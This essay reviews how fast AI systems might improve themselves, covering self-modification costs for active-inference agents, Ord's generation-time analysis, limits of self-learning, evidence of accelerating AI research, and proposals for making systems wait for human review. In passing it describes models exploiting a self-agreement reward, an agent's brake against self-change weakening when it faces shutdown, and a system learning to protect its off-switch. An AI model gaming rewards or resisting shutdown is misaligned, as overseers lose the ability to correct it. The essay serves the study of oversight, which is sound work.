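Risk measures how far the outcomes the agent expects are from the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity measures how unsure the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world. In the greenhouse, a plan that will probably make the plants wilt has high risk, and a plan that relies on an erratic thermometer has high ambiguity.

The agent can score a change to itself in the same way. If it alters how it perceives, it cannot easily predict what its successor will see, so ambiguity rises. According to *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, the resulting uncertainty grows at least as fast as the square of the change, so doubling the change at least quadruples the minimum uncertainty it adds. If the agent alters what it wants, its successor may pursue outcomes that the present agent does not prefer, so risk rises. The agent judges the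 change by its present preferences, as does the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues studied.

A squared cost could give an agent a reason to divide a large change into small ones. A single change of size 10 would cost at least 100, but ten changes of size 1 could cost as little as 10 in total. But according to the paper, the costs compound when one change builds on another, and the minimum cost of altered perception does not depend on the path. This should deter an agent that considers the whole series in advance, though an agent that looks only one step ahead might still make a long series of small changes.

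The simulations used small decision problems in which the agent could not observe the state of the world directly. Its models had between 28 and 1,738 parameters, and the changes followed four kinds of path. The costs matched the mathematical predictions. This is a useful check on the mathematics but weak evidence about large systems, because today's language models have billions of parameters and do not choose their actions by calculating expected free energy.

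The agent also has less reason to avoid changing its preferences when it expects to do badly by staying as it is. Suppose the greenhouse agent prefers a 90% chance of healthy plants. Its risk is the distance between the probabilities it expects and those it prefers, calculated with the standard measure. In a normal year it expects a 90% chance, so its risk is 0, and a change to itself that made the chance 50% would raise the risk to 0.51. In a severe drought it expects only a 10% chance, so its risk is already 1.76, and the same change would lower it to 0.51.

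*The Explosion Afraid of Itself* defends this as what an aligned agent would want in a crisis it shares with people. But the agent itself judges how bad its prospects are, so a planned shutdown could weaken the brake, as it could weaken Goertzel's metagoals.

The brake is weakest on changes to the agent's beliefs about how the world works, so an agent could keep its preferences and perception steady while rapidly learning better ways to get what it wants. This helps keep goals stable but gives little reason to expect capability to grow slowly. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) proposes a direct cost for changing beliefs, which increases with the distance between the old beliefs and the new. Such a cost could slow learning too, but it would also slow the agent's recovery from its mistakes.

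### The intelligence explosion and the length of a cycle

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for rapid growth in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

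Good's argument gives a reason for improvement to continue but does not determine its speed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, work out when growth would run away. Let I be a system's capability, and suppose that

growth rate of I = a × Iᵖ

If p is 1, capability grows exponentially. If p is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity in a finite time. With a starting capability of 1, an a of 1 per year and a p of 2, it does so after one year. Jafari and colleagues also derive ceilings on growth from limits such as power, cooling and memory, and show when these limits rule out runaway growth.

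In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) objects that formulas of this kind implicitly assume continuous improvement, although a real system has to finish one improvement before it can use it to make the next. He calls the time each improvement takes the generation time. If the system above improved itself only once a year, adding the square of its capability each time, its capability would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but capability is still finite at every date.

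For capability to reach infinity in a finite time, the cycles have to get shorter. Suppose each cycle adds one unit of capability, and the first takes a year. The table shows how many years a given number of cycles takes under three patterns of cycle length.

| Cycles | Every cycle takes 1 year | Each cycle takes half as long as the last | Cycle n takes 1/n years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
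| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| infinitely many | never | 2 | never |

If capability rises by equal gains at fixed intervals, it never reaches infinity in a finite time. If the intervals are instead 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on, each cycle takes half of the time remaining before the two-year mark, so infinitely many cycles fit into two years and capability passes every finite level within that time. Intervals of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so capability is still finite at any given time.

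Ord proves that, in general, capability in cycles of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the intervals add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the intervals shrink too slowly to have a finite total, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gains.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades, and training a model from scratch with a better method takes months. An agent can rewrite the program around its model in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out if the model itself stays the same, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

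A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite, but growth can still be very fast. If the halving in the table stopped when a cycle took about a day, the system would reach that minimum in just under two years. It would then gain a unit of capability every day, whereas its first unit took a year. If each daily cycle instead added 1% to its capability, the system would be 38 times as capable a year later. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into each year.

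He also explains that a few months of data are not enough to tell whether an explosion has begun, because growth rates may rise for a while and then level off when the generation time stops falling. He suggests that requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times may be good policy.

### What a system can learn from itself

A system that learns only from itself faces a different limit. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) draws on a theorem that if the system alone decides what counts as correct, its learning loop cannot gain information about an outside standard beyond what it had at the start. If a new pest arrives in the greenhouse, the system will not detect it by reanalyzing last year's data.

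But a system can become more capable without new information. A chess program that knows the rules can improve greatly by playing against itself, because the rules already determine which moves are good and the program needs only computation to find them. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework* therefore treats its result as an upper limit and does not claim that capability cannot grow. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that different methods can make different parts of the same information usable. It also argues that a change is an improvement only by some criterion, and that this criterion must stay meaningful as the system changes.

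In experiments on language models, a poor criterion fails quickly. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on their own output improve, then level off below what outside supervision achieves. In one line of work, researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improved at first, but with prolonged training it learned to exploit the reward and its performance suddenly collapsed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* also finds that most autonomous improvement loops level off rapidly.

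These findings are strong evidence against a model improving itself indefinitely in isolation, but much weaker evidence against fast improvement where an outside check is easy to run. An AI that works on AI can run its code, train a small model and measure the result, and each experiment gives it new information.

### One system that learns, and laboratories that build the next one

The AGI researchers' arguments concern a single system that changes while it works, but most of the evidence on speed comes from laboratories that use AI systems to help build their successors. Chen, Licheng Wang and Qu put automated AI research in a separate category because its improvements compound across systems rather than within one. A laboratory can run many copies of a model at once, and the next model may learn in a single training run what a deployed system would take years to learn.

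METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work probably explained most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

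Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. For better methods alone to double the overall pace, they would have to improve two to three times as fast.
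2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure by now may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, it partly supports both sides. Resources do hold research back, since ten times the labour only doubled the pace. But doubling the pace at a leading laboratory is already a large change, and better models may multiply the labour again.

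Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates how soon AI could automate AI research from what would happen next. The METR report persuaded him that full automation is closer than he had thought, but he considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

A second body of evidence comes from the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven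 times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. This is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in which Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the decline in loss should slow again once it has used up the backlog.

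Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Broader measures do not show the same sharp break. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. The evidence for a recent acceleration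 is good, but the sevenfold figure describes one laboratory's loss on one sample of code, so it is a poor estimate of how much faster AI in general is improving.

None of this shows that a single deployed system can grow explosively, so the AGI researchers may still be right about AERA and NARS. But their reasons for expecting gradual growth apply poorly to the laboratories. Much of the relevant experience is digital, the systems start with vast knowledge, and each new model can be a large step beyond the last. People at the laboratories still decide when to train and release the next model, which is an advantage over a system that rewrites itself as it works. Ord fears that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

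### Bounded, slow and predictable

AERA's designers call their aim "bounded" self-improvement. The bounds concern the system's mission, its architecture, and its resources and knowledge, and none of them limits how fast the system improves. Suppose hardware limits a system to 1,000 times its present capability, and the system doubles its capability every three days. It will reach the limit in a month. If its overseers need six weeks to evaluate a new version, the system will stop growing before they finish evaluating the first one, without ever having exceeded its bounds.

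Its growth was also predictable, since anyone could have calculated the date in advance. A forecast helps only if it lets people prepare or stop the process. Even slow growth may be hard to predict, because a single new belief can change behaviour abruptly, as it did in the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds.

Whether people can keep up also depends on how fast they work. If a review takes five days, reviewers have time to spare when the system changes materially every ten days, but they fall behind by three reviews every ten days when it changes every two. AI may help them work faster, but Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it.

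Designers could make a system wait for its reviewers instead of hoping that its growth will stay gradual on its own. Kaplan describes a similar proposal by Pachocki, in which each laboratory would commit not to cross agreed limits on loss and other measures until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Kaplan agrees that people must avoid self-improvement without human oversight, but thinks a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Lorica explains two of them. Laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the pause finding better ways to train models.

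A deployed system could follow a simpler rule, in which a fixed part of it blocks each important change until people have approved the previous one. The rule would remove some of the adaptability its designers want, especially in an emergency. Without it, Steunebrink's deadline for stable values could arrive before the teachers are ready. For example, a year of lessons would not help if the system learned to protect its off-switch in the first month.
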